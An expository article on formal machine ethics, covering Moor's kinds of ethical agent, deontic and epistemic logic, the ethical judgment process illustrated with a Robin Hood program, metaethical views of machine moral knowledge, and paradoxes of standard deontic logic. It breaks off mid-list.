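# Formal machine ethics: how artificial agents represent moral knowledge and reach moral judgments

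## Machine ethics and the formal tools it uses

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral decision-making into machines. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) gives its other names (machine morality, artificial morality, computational ethics) and distinguishes it from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. In formal machine ethics, researchers write moral rules, values and principles as logical formulas, and a program uses those formulas and a description of the situation to work out whether an act is right.

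Suppose a robot in a nursing home brings a patient her pill and she refuses it. The robot can accept her refusal, ask again in an hour, or tell a nurse. The builders of one real robot wrote in Scientific American that they had given it an ethical principle for deciding how often to remind a patient to take a medication.

To judge what to do, the robot needs facts, such as what the pill is for, how much harm a missed dose will do and how soon, and whether the patient understood what she was refusing. It also needs moral rules, such as "respect a patient's refusal" and "prevent serious harm", which conflict here. So it needs a way to combine them, such as a ranking that puts preventing serious harm above respecting a refusal. Any of these three parts can fail while the others work. For example, a robot with excellent rules but an out-of-date prescription list might call the nurse because it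 doesn't know that the pill the patient refused is only a vitamin.

The robot's moral model consists of the vocabulary for describing the situation, the store of rules, and the procedure that applies them. The rules are its moral knowledge, whether or not they are true. Its verdict on this act this morning is a moral judgment, distinct from the rules behind it. Its factual beliefs are what it takes to be true about the pill and the patient.

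Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, divides any decision into four steps: identifying the problem, weighing the relevant objectives and preferences, working out the options and constraints, and choosing. A moral decision also takes other people's objectives and preferences into account. Slavkovik adds that for most computational agents, somebody supplies nearly everything except the choice as data, because it is still hard for a machine to recognize what is happening around it. This partly explains why so much formal work concentrates on choosing.

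### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

An often-cited 2006 classification by the philosopher James Moor addresses how much moral reasoning has to happen inside the machine. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his 2009 restatement for general readers, starts with ethical impact agents, which are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount without containing any representation of honesty. Explicit ethical agents hold general principles, apply them to varied situations and resolve conflicts between them. Full ethical agents do all that and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

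In the nursing home, a pill box with a buzzer is an ethical impact agent. A dispenser that stays locked for four hours after each dose is an implicit ethical agent. The robot that weighs the patient's refusal against the harm of a missed dose is an explicit ethical agent.

Moor recommends explicit agency as the target because full agency is too much to aim for and implicit agency too little. He doesn't see the lack of consciousness as a problem, since a chess program also lacks it and still plays well by getting the right information and processing it well. He also thinks the most credible test of a robot's moral competence is to ask for its justifications, because humans often disagree about the verdicts. This suits formal work well, because a logic needs explicit premises, and the derivation of a verdict from them is a justification of sorts that a person can check line by line.

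*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether "machine ethics" names one consistent notion, because weak versions count things as "having an ethics" that nobody would normally accept as having one, while strong versions may apply to nothing. Moor's explicit agents fall between these versions, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree.

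Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, go further and redefine the distinction. They object that Moor leaves "ethical" undefined, and that his test requires inspecting the machine's internal reasoning, which may be too opaque in a complex system. On their account, a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate that expectation. Explicit agency requires that some theory of which actions count as ethical predict the machine's behaviour better than any known rival, and that nobody can guarantee the machine will always pick one of those actions. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner that generally avoids pushing toddlers down stairs, although there is no proof that it always will.

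Oddly, under this test a logic-based robot counts as only an implicit ethical agent if its makers can prove in advance that it will always comply, however many principles it contains. The same is true of a machine that picks the highest number from a table of utilities. The test suits Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' concern with legal liability, because a provably safe machine that does harm is a defective product, while a machine that decides for itself calls for something closer to a standard of due care. Moor's version is more useful for studying how a machine represents moral knowledge and reasons from it, because it depends on the machine's internal workings.

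### Where the moral content comes from

The standard division of methods for building ethical machines goes back to *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). In a top-down design, engineers encode the moral rules before the machine starts operating. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns what matters morally from examples or its environment. A hybrid design combines the two approaches.

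A top-down care robot would be programmed with its rule about refusals, whereas a bottom-up one might learn a similar rule from a few hundred cases that nurses had judged. The top-down approach is limited because no list of rules covers every situation. Allen, Wallach and Smit add that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible acts, or none, and that some are impossible to compute in full because the consequences of an act never stop. In the bottom-up approach, designers lose control over what the machine learns. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a hybrid agent that learns by trial and reward but also has a layer of rules about what it has moral reason to do. Designers can optionally add a ranking that determines which obligation takes priority when the agent can't meet both.

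Whoever writes the rules, or labels the examples, usually leans on one of three families of ethical theory.

Consequentialism judges an act by its results. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A consequentialist robot would estimate how the patient and everyone else would fare if it insisted, waited or called the nurse, and choose the act with the best total.

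Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges an act by whether it conforms to moral rules or duties. The robot might have a duty not to override a competent patient's refusal, even if overriding it would do her some good.

In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do. The robot would need some model of a kind and honest nurse. Because character is hard to write down as rules, programmers have found this family of theories the most difficult to implement.

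Some systems are hard to sort into these families. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, had two philosophers and a computer scientist classify the published systems by ethical theory. After several rounds of discussion, they couldn't agree on four of the papers and labelled them "Ambiguous".

### Propositions, worlds and three operators

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false in a given situation. Let *r* stand for "the patient refuses the pill", *h* for "missing this dose does her serious harm" and *n* for "the robot tells the nurse". A rule links propositions, and one of the robot's rules might be:

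(*r* ∧ *h*) → O*n*

Here ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", and O means "it ought to be that". A program given *r*, *h* and this rule derives O*n*, which means that the robot ought to tell the nurse.

The odd symbol is O. Whether "*r* and *h*" is true depends only on whether *r* is true and whether *h* is true. O doesn't behave like that, since the robot may have a duty to tell the nurse whether or not it actually does so. Logicians handle this by looking past the actual situation to possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, with every proposition settled one way or the other. Take it as given that the patient refuses. That leaves two open propositions, and so four worlds:

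| World | Does missing the dose do serious harm? | Does the robot tell the nurse? | World(s) where the robot does as it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | no | yes | 4 |
| 4 | no | no | 4 |

The last column gives an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that matter for judging a claim made there. This relation holds the medical facts fixed, because the robot can't change them, and assumes a second rule requiring the robot to leave a harmless refusal alone. O*n* is true at a world when *n* is true at every world it links to. Suppose the actual world is world 2, which links only to world 1. The robot tells the nurse in world 1, so O*n* is true at world 2 even though the robot keeps quiet there. O*n* is false at world 4.

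"Knows" works the same way, except that its links connect the actual world to every world that the robot's information leaves open. Suppose the robot heard the refusal and knows it has told nobody, but has no reliable information about what the pill does. Then it can't tell world 2 from world 4. The patient refuses in both, so K*r* ("the robot knows that *r*") is true. But *h* is true in one and false in the other, so K*h* and K¬*h* are both false, where ¬ means "not". Links for knowledge must include the actual world, which guarantees that nobody knows a falsehood. Links for duty don't have to include it, because the robot may well behave badly in the actual world.

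Belief also lacks this property. Suppose the prescription list still describes the pill as a vitamin, but the doctor replaced it with heart medicine an hour ago. The robot trusts the list, so its belief links from world 2 lead only to world 4. B¬*h* ("the robot believes that missing the dose does no serious harm") is then true at world 2, where missing the dose does serious harm. The operators can also be nested. O*n* is false at world 4, so at world 2 the robot believes that it has no duty to tell the nurse, written B¬O*n*. It does have that duty, so it reaches the wrong verdict even though its rules and inference are correct.

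The logic of O is deontic logic, which has its own axioms and some well-known paradoxes. The logic of K is epistemic and that of B is doxastic, and all three are modal logics. Researchers still build on these logics. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, uses a modal logic with quantifiers ("all" and "some") to evaluate acts together with the agent's purpose in three cases from Kantian ethics. Olson gives the system ordinary background facts but no ready-made moral intuitions.

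### From the first proposals to the 2025 survey

Machine ethics took shape as a field in the mid-2000s, but some of its ideas are older. Peter Danielson was designing virtuous robots for virtual games in 1992. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did and tries to pick out the machine. According to Allen, Wallach and Smit, a 2005 symposium of the American AI association, AAAI, already included most of the later approaches: a system that learned from cases of informed consent, an attempt to mechanise deontic logic, a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions and a tool for analysing rules through cases.

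The field grew more slowly than the discussion around it. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases for implementations and got about 700 results. After filtering these and following up related work, they had 49 papers describing 48 machines. That is a small number for about fifteen years, though their criteria were strict and excluded purely theoretical work.

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, is the most recent broad survey. It mainly covers explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense and sorts the work by three questions.

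The source of an agent's moral guidance may be general rules such as Kant's categorical imperative, rules for one domain such as the UK Highway Code, assessments of consequences, virtues, or collections of human judgments. One such collection, from the Moral Machine experiment, contains over 40 million decisions about unavoidable accidents involving self-driving cars.

Decision covers how the system gets from that guidance to a choice, and here Zhong and colleagues keep the division into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs. Systems guided by rules or consequences are usually top-down, and those guided by datasets are usually bottom-up. They admit that the boundaries are somewhat subjective, and that one reader may call a system "bottom-up" when another would call it "hybrid".

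To evaluate a system, researchers may measure how much computation it uses or how well it performs ethically, either by experiment or by formal methods. The standard for ethical performance can be what an ethical theory requires or how people in fact judge. For example, if the theory requires leaving a patient alone but most people would pester her, a care robot could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

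### Machine ethics and AI alignment

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, overlaps with machine ethics. Vishwanath and Slavkovik compare the two fields in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025). Machine ethics draws mostly on moral philosophy and tries to make machines capable of ethical decisions. Alignment draws more on human preferences and consensus, and its best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Because people disagree about moral theory, many alignment researchers would rather look for principles that people with different views can all accept than implement a single theory.

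Vishwanath and Slavkovik also describe alignment as the pessimistic school and machine ethics as the hopeful one. That seems too neat, since Allen, Wallach and Smit argued for machine ethics partly because "ethically oblivious" systems could do harm. Vishwanath and Slavkovik more usefully point out that consensus depends on whom the developers ask and shifts over time. They suggest that norms with logical definitions could make up for some of these weaknesses.

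## From stored moral knowledge to a moral judgment

*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) introduces the ethical judgment process, a procedure that takes an agent from its stored moral knowledge to a judgment. The process keeps an agent's beliefs, moral rules and method of settling conflicts separate, so it's possible to change one and see how this affects the judgment. An agent can use the same process to choose its own acts and to judge those of other agents.

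### The good and the right

Cointe and colleagues divide moral knowledge into two parts. A theory of the good consists of moral values, such as generosity and honesty, and moral rules, which label acts as good or bad in particular circumstances. A theory of the right determines which act is acceptable given the agent's morals, desires and abilities. In their example, a starving orphan steals an apple from a supermarket. The theft is bad under the theory of the good but may still be acceptable under a theory of the right.

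Many philosophers limit a theory of the good to what is worth having or promoting, and place a rule against killing in the theory of the right. In the ethical judgment process, that rule is part of the theory of the good, and the theory of the right consists of methods for deciding what to do when rules and desires conflict.

### Four stages

The process builds on the belief–desire–intention model, a common design for software agents. Agents of this type keep separate records of what they take to be true (beliefs), a list of goals (desires) and what they have decided to do (intentions).

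| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The state of the world | Beliefs and desires |
| Evaluation | Beliefs, desires and a list of actions with their conditions and consequences | The actions the agent can perform, and the actions that serve its desires |
| Goodness | Beliefs, desires, actions, value supports and moral rules | The moral actions |
| Rightness | The possible, desirable and moral actions, the ethical principles and a ranking of those principles | The rightful actions |

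The goodness stage doesn't depend on the results of the evaluation stage, so a gift can be a moral act even if the agent has no money and no desire to give.

A value support links a value to an act and to the circumstances in which the act promotes that value:

⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩

Here α stands for any agent, so giving to α promotes generosity when the giver believes that α is poor. A gift to a rich person can therefore still count as generous if the giver believes that person is poor. A value can have several supports. Honesty, for instance, can mean both not telling people what one doesn't believe and speaking up when their beliefs differ from one's own.

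A moral rule combines some circumstances, an act or a value, and a label:

⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩

⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩

So killing a human is immoral, and being honest with a liar is quite good. The blank marks what the rule leaves unspecified. The rule about liars doesn't mention an act, so the agent needs the value supports to work out which acts are honest. A programmer can therefore change how the agent judges conduct towards liars by adding a new support for honesty, without changing the rule.

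Cointe and colleagues use general rules about values for virtue ethics and specific rules about acts for duty-based ethics. They also allow for consequentialist rules about outcomes. Their example of a consequentialist rule is an article of the French code of medical ethics that requires doctors to avoid acts likely to discredit the profession, but this looks at least as much like a duty.

An ethical principle is a function that takes an act and the agent's beliefs, desires, moral rules and values, and returns "true" if the act is right by that principle and "false" if it isn't. Because principles can return different results for the same act, the agent also needs preferences among them. P3 ≻ P2 means that the agent ranks principle P3 above P2.

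Cointe and colleagues illustrate the rightness stage with a case based on Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. A fugitive is hiding in a householder's home. A killer comes to the door, asks where the fugitive is, and threatens to kill the householder if he doesn't cooperate. The householder's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and he desires to avoid trouble with the killer. He has three principles:

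- P1: do an act if it is possible and at least one moral rule or desire supports it.
- P2: avoid an act if at least one moral rule forbids it.
- P3: follow the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a bad side effect only under certain conditions.

| Act | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | true | false | true |
| Lie | true | false | false |
| Refuse to answer | true | true | true |

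Suppose the householder ranks his principles P3 ≻ P2 ≻ P1. Telling the truth and refusing to answer both satisfy P3, so they tie on his top-ranked principle. If he breaks the tie using the next principle, P2, he should refuse, because only refusing satisfies it. Without a tie-breaking rule he faces a dilemma, in the sense that no option is best according to his principles.

Telling the truth satisfies P3, which is strange because it would probably get the fugitive killed. The doctrine requires a proportionately grave reason for allowing the harm, and people could disagree about whether the threat to the householder is grave enough. Cointe and colleagues leave P3 as an abstract function, so the example doesn't show how a program would arrive at "true". If the entry were "false", refusing would win without a tie-break.

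### Robin Hood gives to Paul

For their full demonstration, Cointe and colleagues wrote a small program about Robin Hood in answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to rules with exceptions. The program's agents can give, steal, tax, court or wait.

They didn't implement the awareness stage, and entered Robin's beliefs by hand. Slavkovik's remark that somebody usually supplies everything except the choice applies here too. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor agent, that Prince John and Peter are rich, that Marian is unmarried and that he himself isn't poor. His desires are to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich.

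At the evaluation stage, the program checks the conditions of each action. Giving requires that the giver not be poor, and Robin is not, so he can give to anyone. The program models consequences crudely, since any gift makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. The actions that serve Robin's desires are courting Marian and stealing from Prince John or Peter.

At the goodness stage, the value supports classify giving as generous, and stealing and taxing as not generous. Under one of Robin's moral rules, generosity to the poor is moral. The program derives that giving to Paul is moral and that taxing him is not.

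The rightness stage uses six principles. Cointe and colleagues give most of them only short code names, but Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, a report from the same project, explain what they mean. From most to least preferred, an act should be:

1. possible, moral and desired, with no immoral consequences
2. possible and moral but not desired, with no immoral consequences
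3. possible and desired, with no immoral consequences
4. possible and moral, with no immoral consequences
5. possible and not undesirable, with no immoral consequences
6. possible and desired

(Boissier and colleagues describe principle 6 as covering every possible act that isn't undesirable. That can't be right, because all the acts in their results would then satisfy it, and only the three desired ones do.)

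The program tests eleven acts: five gifts, four thefts, courting Marian and waiting. None satisfies principle 1, because Robin has no desire to give and nothing he does desire is moral under his rules. Giving to Paul is the only act that satisfies principle 2. The program discards an act if another satisfies a more preferred principle, so Robin's verdict is to give to Paul.

### Changing one thing at a time

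*Building ethical collectives* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) lists Robin Hood's moral rules in a simplified version of the story. It is immoral to tax or steal from the poor, moral to give to them, and not moral to give to anyone else. Friar Tuck has a stricter rule, that stealing from anyone is immoral.

The table combines these rules with the six principles. Only the verdicts for the original case come from Cointe and colleagues' program, but readers can work out the others by hand.

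| Change to the original case | Most preferred principle that any act satisfies | Robin's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Give to Paul |
| Robin believes that Paul is rich | 3 | Court Marian, or steal from Prince John, Peter or Paul |
| Robin adopts Friar Tuck's rule about stealing | 2 | Give to Paul |
| Robin believes that Paul is rich and adopts Friar Tuck's rule | 3 | Court Marian |
| Robin ranks principle 3 above principle 2 | 3 | Court Marian, or steal from Prince John or Peter |

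Because of one false belief, Robin judges that he may rob Paul, whom he should help. His moral knowledge is the same with or without that belief, so it makes more sense to correct his information about Paul than to rewrite his rules.

Friar Tuck's rule, by contrast, makes no difference as long as Robin knows that Paul is poor. Robin gives to Paul either way, so someone who watched only his gifts couldn't tell whether he thinks robbing the rich is wrong. The rule affects what he does once he believes that Paul is rich. For the same reason, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises moral tests for language models that focus on predicting verdicts.

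The new ranking doesn't change the theory of the good. Giving to Paul is still moral, and stealing from Peter is still merely not immoral. But Robin now satisfies his desires before doing his moral duty, as long as he does nothing immoral. Like the rules, the ranking is part of the agent's stored moral knowledge, and the rules alone don't determine what the agent will do.

Boissier and colleagues (in the 2018 report) also describe a Robin with a single principle, that an act is right if it is possible, desired and moral. This Robin does desire to give to the poor, so he gives to a poor peasant. But if he fails to notice that the peasant is poor, no act satisfies the principle and he faces a dilemma. An agent with a ranked list of principles avoids this by moving down to a weaker one. This isn't obviously an improvement, since an agent that gets stuck could ask somebody for help, while the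 Robin with six principles steals from people.

### Judging other agents

An agent may need to judge others, for instance before delegating a task to one of them. It does this by running the ethical judgment process on the other agent's action. The action counts as rightful if it is among the rightful actions the process produces, and as moral if it is among the moral ones. The result depends on whose beliefs, rules and principles the judge uses, and Cointe and colleagues distinguish three cases.

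In a blind judgment, the judge knows only what the other agent did, so it uses its own beliefs, desires, rules and principles throughout.

In a partially informed judgment, the judge knows the other agent's beliefs and desires, its theory of the good, or its theory of the right, and uses them in place of its own. For example, a judge that knows a doctor's theory of the good can judge the doctor by the medical code of ethics, even though the code doesn't apply to the judge.

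In a fully informed judgment, the judge uses all of the other agent's beliefs, desires, rules and principles, and so reproduces the other's whole process.

In the Robin Hood program, Little John gives money to Peter. Robin believes Peter is rich and would have given the money to Paul, so his blind judgment is that Little John acted unethically. (Under Robin's code, any action other than his own best choice is unethical, so Little John would also have failed by waiting.) But Little John believes Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin keeps his own morals but judges again using Little John's beliefs, he finds the gift ethical.

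In a fully informed judgment, the judge checks only whether an agent followed its own ethics. If Prince John's rules made taxing the poor moral and his principles endorsed it, a fully informed judge would find his taxes ethical. Cointe and colleagues accept that every judgment is relative to the beliefs, rules and principles used to reach it.

An agent can't easily learn another agent's ethics. Agents can't always ask each other, and Boissier and colleagues, in their 2018 report, point out how little they can learn by watching. If Little John only checks whether Friar Tuck's conduct complies with a rule against robbing the poor, he won't discover that Friar Tuck's rule is more general. An agent that judges another's conduct unethical also can't tell from that verdict alone whether they differ over the facts, the good or the right. It may also judge too soon. If Little John robs a rich man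 and becomes rich himself, Robin shouldn't immediately treat him as one of the rich, since Little John's ethics will lead him to give the money away.

These errors can affect how agents cooperate. In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent uses its judgments to build an image of another agent's ethics, computes trust from that image and uses the trust to decide how to cooperate. The paper demonstrates this with agents that manage financial assets. An agent that judges blindly could distrust a partner with the same moral rules, because the two have different information.

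### In what sense the store holds knowledge

A programmer would say that Robin and Friar Tuck each have a "knowledge base", even though they disagree about robbing the rich, because "knowledge" in that phrase just means information in a form that a program can reason from. Philosophers usually require more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* explains that, on the traditional view, knowing something requires at least a true, justified belief.

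Whether a moral rule could meet that standard depends on what moral claims are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) sorts the main positions by asking whether moral claims purport to report facts and whether any are true. Moral realists answer yes to both. They hold that "stealing is wrong" purports to report a fact, just as "the cat is black" does. Many also hold that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks.

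Noncognitivists deny that moral claims report facts. The philosopher A. J. Ayer held that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, and that "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror might.

Noncognitivism is one form of anti-realism, the rejection of moral realism. Another is error theory, according to which moral claims do try to report facts but none of them succeeds. Error theorists think about moral claims roughly as atheists think about religious ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* adds a third view, non-objectivism, on which moral facts exist but depend on us. A diamond's price depends on what people think it is worth, whereas its being made of carbon doesn't, and non-objectivists think that wrongness is more like the price. (Philosophers who don't build objectivity into realism would count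 some of these people as realists.)

Noncognitivists have to say that Robin's store contains no moral knowledge in the strict sense because its rules express no beliefs, and error theorists have to say so because the beliefs the rules express aren't true. A non-objectivist can allow moral knowledge, just as people can know the price of a diamond. Realism also allows it but doesn't guarantee it, because if moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, everyone could be wrong about them.

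One old argument against realism starts from how much people disagree about morality. Some realists reply that most of these disputes are really about ordinary facts. The ethical judgment process can be used to test this reply in particular cases, at least for artificial agents. Robin and Little John stop disagreeing once Robin uses Little John's beliefs, so their dispute was about who was poor. Robin and Friar Tuck would still disagree about robbing Prince John even if they shared every factual belief. A realist has to explain such disputes differently, for instance by arguing that emotions or interests distort one side's view.

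### What each view lets an engineer hope for

In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) ask what these positions mean for building a machine that makes moral judgments. A realist can hope for what they call a moral microscope, a machine that would detect moral facts that people miss. It might avoid some human distortions, such as the tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims grows.

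But nobody could check a moral microscope directly against the moral facts. Frank and Klincewicz argue that people would have to compare its answers with their own values, principles and judgments about other cases. If it disagreed with their most careful conclusions, they would have to decide whether to trust the machine or themselves. They would have this problem even if moral realism were true.

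An anti-realist can expect a machine only to do what people do when they form moral judgments. Frank and Klincewicz compare such a machine to a weather model, which takes inputs and predicts outputs. The machine would simulate human moral psychology, including its flaws. Realists could build one too, since simulating how people judge doesn't depend on whether their judgments track moral facts.

Moral judgment is harder to engineer if noncognitivism is right and moral judgments are emotions or desires. A machine would then need emotions or desires to really make them, and Frank and Klincewicz find it difficult to say what it would take to give a machine fear or happiness. Robin's "desires" are only entries in a program, and they play no part in making an act moral. Cointe and colleagues left emotions out so that an agent could justify its behaviour by its values, rules and principles.

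A noncognitivist could still use the store. On Allan Gibbard's version of noncognitivism, making a moral judgment means accepting norms about what is forbidden, permitted or required. A care robot's rules could then record the norms a hospital accepts, although logicians have to explain how norms can serve as premises if they are neither true nor false.

Frank and Klincewicz look for the combination of views that would be easiest to implement. Their machine would issue judgments with the structure of sentences, whether or not any moral reality corresponds to them, and the judgments wouldn't have to motivate it. They think this comes closest to fictionalism, a type of error theory that recommends keeping moral language for practical reasons even though it is systematically mistaken. They concede that being easy to implement doesn't make a view of morality correct.

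An engineer can treat the contents of the store as working premises and have the program work out what follows from them and the agent's beliefs. This reading is more modest than fictionalism, which makes a controversial claim of its own. A realist may hope that the premises are true, a noncognitivist may regard them as norms that somebody accepts, and an error theorist may regard them as useful fictions. All three can agree that Robin's premises lead to giving to Paul.

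Working premises can still be better or worse. John Rawls described an ideal called reflective equilibrium, in which a person's general moral principles fit their judgments about particular cases. When the two conflict, people move towards this ideal by revising whichever seems less secure. For example, Robin's designers might be appalled that his rules let him rob Paul because of a mistake about how much money Paul has. They could adopt Friar Tuck's rule, or keep Robin's rule and require much better evidence that someone is rich before he steals from them.

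The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects to this kind of justification, arguing that any coherent set of beliefs has equally coherent rivals that contradict it. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues that moral beliefs must also fit with non-moral ones, and expects this broader test to exclude sets that are coherent but perverse. It would probably exclude some, but Robin's rules and Friar Tuck's could both pass.

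## Writing duties in deontic logic

The moral rules in the Robin Hood program label acts as moral or immoral. Many other rules state what someone ought to do, may do or must not do. Deontic logic is the logic of such statements. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded its modern form in 1951, modeling it on the logic of necessity and possibility.

### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system is standard deontic logic, or SDL. (The name is out of date, as Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, point out, because logicians no longer treat it as the standard.) Its language consists of propositions, the connectives "not", "and", "or" (written ∨) and "if … then", and the operator O. Two definitions add permission and prohibition:

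- P*p* means ¬O¬*p*. An act is permitted if there is no duty to avoid it.
- F*p* means O¬*p*. An act is forbidden if there is a duty to avoid it.

O works as it did in the table about the refused pill. In SDL, the worlds that a world links to are called its ideal worlds. At a given world, *p* is obligatory if it is true in all of that world's ideal worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one and forbidden if it is true in none. Every world must have at least one ideal world.

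SDL adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- Axiom K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and it ought to be that *p*, then it ought to be that *q*.
- Axiom D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if *p* is a theorem, meaning that it is provable without any premises, then O*p* is a theorem too.

Axiom D holds because every world has an ideal world. If O*p* and O¬*p* were both true, *p* would have to be both true and false there. Necessitation holds because theorems are true in every world, including the ideal ones. An odd result of necessitation is that the robot always has a duty to either tell the nurse or not tell her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) objects that "nothing is obligatory" seems true of a universe without rational agents, but can never be true in SDL.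 Logicians mostly keep the rule for convenience.

Two further principles follow from these, and both cause problems even though they seem harmless. Inheritance means that if *p* → *q* is a theorem, so is O*p* → O*q*. (Necessitation gives O(*p* → *q*), from which K gives O*p* → O*q*.) Aggregation means that O*p* and O*q* together imply O(*p* ∧ *q*).

### Ross's paradox

In 1941, before SDL existed, Alf Ross published an example that now counts as a problem for inheritance. Suppose you ought to mail a letter, O*m*. "If you mail it, you mail it or burn it" is a theorem. By inheritance, you therefore ought to mail the letter or burn it, O(*m* ∨ *b*), a duty you can fulfil by burning it.

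The inference is correct given what O means in SDL, because if you mail the letter in every ideal world, you also mail it or burn it in every ideal world. Defenders of SDL add that the conclusion sounds wrong only because nobody who knew that you ought to mail the letter would bother to state the weaker duty. Burning the letter still violates the original duty, and the derivation doesn't permit it. This is a fair defence of the logic, but a planner that treated every derived duty as a separate goal might still count burning the letter as a partial success.

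*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes Ross's inference in a benchmark for language models. The inference is an awkward test item because it is valid in SDL but most people reject it.

The Good Samaritan paradox also depends on inheritance. Jones ought to help Smith, whom somebody has robbed. If we write this as "it ought to be that somebody has robbed Smith and Jones helps him", it follows that somebody ought to have robbed Smith. (The paradox of epistemic obligation is a version about what people ought to know.) One reply is that the robbery is a condition of the duty and doesn't belong inside the O. This seems right, but SDL handles conditional duties poorly.

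### Chisholm's paradox

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when someone has violated another obligation. Examples include duties to apologise, pay a fine or repair damage. Robots need such obligations too, because they will sometimes fail to do what they should and then have to decide what to do next.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case that SDL can't handle:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
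2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These sentences are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them", the most natural translation leads to a contradiction:

| Step | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | Sentence 1 |
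| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | Sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬*g* | Sentence 4 |
| 5 | O*g* → O*t* | Step 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | O*t* | Steps 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬*t* | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬*t* | Step 6 and axiom D |

Steps 7 and 8 contradict each other.

The translation puts the "if" inside the O in sentence 2 and outside it in sentence 3, so perhaps that is the mistake. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses a proof assistant, a program that checks logical reasoning, to go through all four combinations:

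| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Contradiction |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| *g* → O*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Both sentences are redundant |

The redundancy arises because the arrow is the "if … then" of propositional logic, which is true whenever the "if" part is false. Since Jones doesn't go, "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them" is true, but so is "if Jones goes, he ought to burn down their barn". Putting the O in front of the whole conditional doesn't help. Jones goes in every ideal world, so "if he doesn't go, he burns down the barn" is true in all of them, and in SDL it therefore ought to be the case. A conditional duty should specify what Jones ought to do if the condition holds, and a plain "if … then" can be true without doing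 that.

The care robot's rule (*r* ∧ *h*) → O*n* has the same weakness. On a morning when the patient takes her pill, the formula is true because *r* ∧ *h* is false, and it would be true even if *n* meant "the robot throws away all her medicine". This does no harm while the program uses only the rules someone has typed in, but it shows that a formula doesn't become one of the hospital's rules just by being true.

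Giving up axiom D is not enough either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that Jones would then have a duty to tell his neighbours and a duty not to, although the story contains no such dilemma. The article also gives an example in which you promise to meet a friend on Friday, ought to apologise on Saturday if you don't, and then break the promise. By aggregation, you ought to both keep your promise and apologise for breaking it, an unwanted result that logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

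### Ranking worlds from best to worst

SDL divides worlds into ideal ones and the rest, so it can't represent making the best of a bad situation. From the late 1960s, Bengt Hansson and other logicians replaced this division with a ranking of worlds from better to worse. They also introduced a conditional obligation, O(*q* | *p*), which means "given *p*, it ought to be that *q*". It is true if *q* holds in all the best of the worlds where *p* holds. An ordinary duty O*q* is a duty under a condition that always holds.

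The following ranking fits Jones's case, from best to worst:

1. He goes and tells them.
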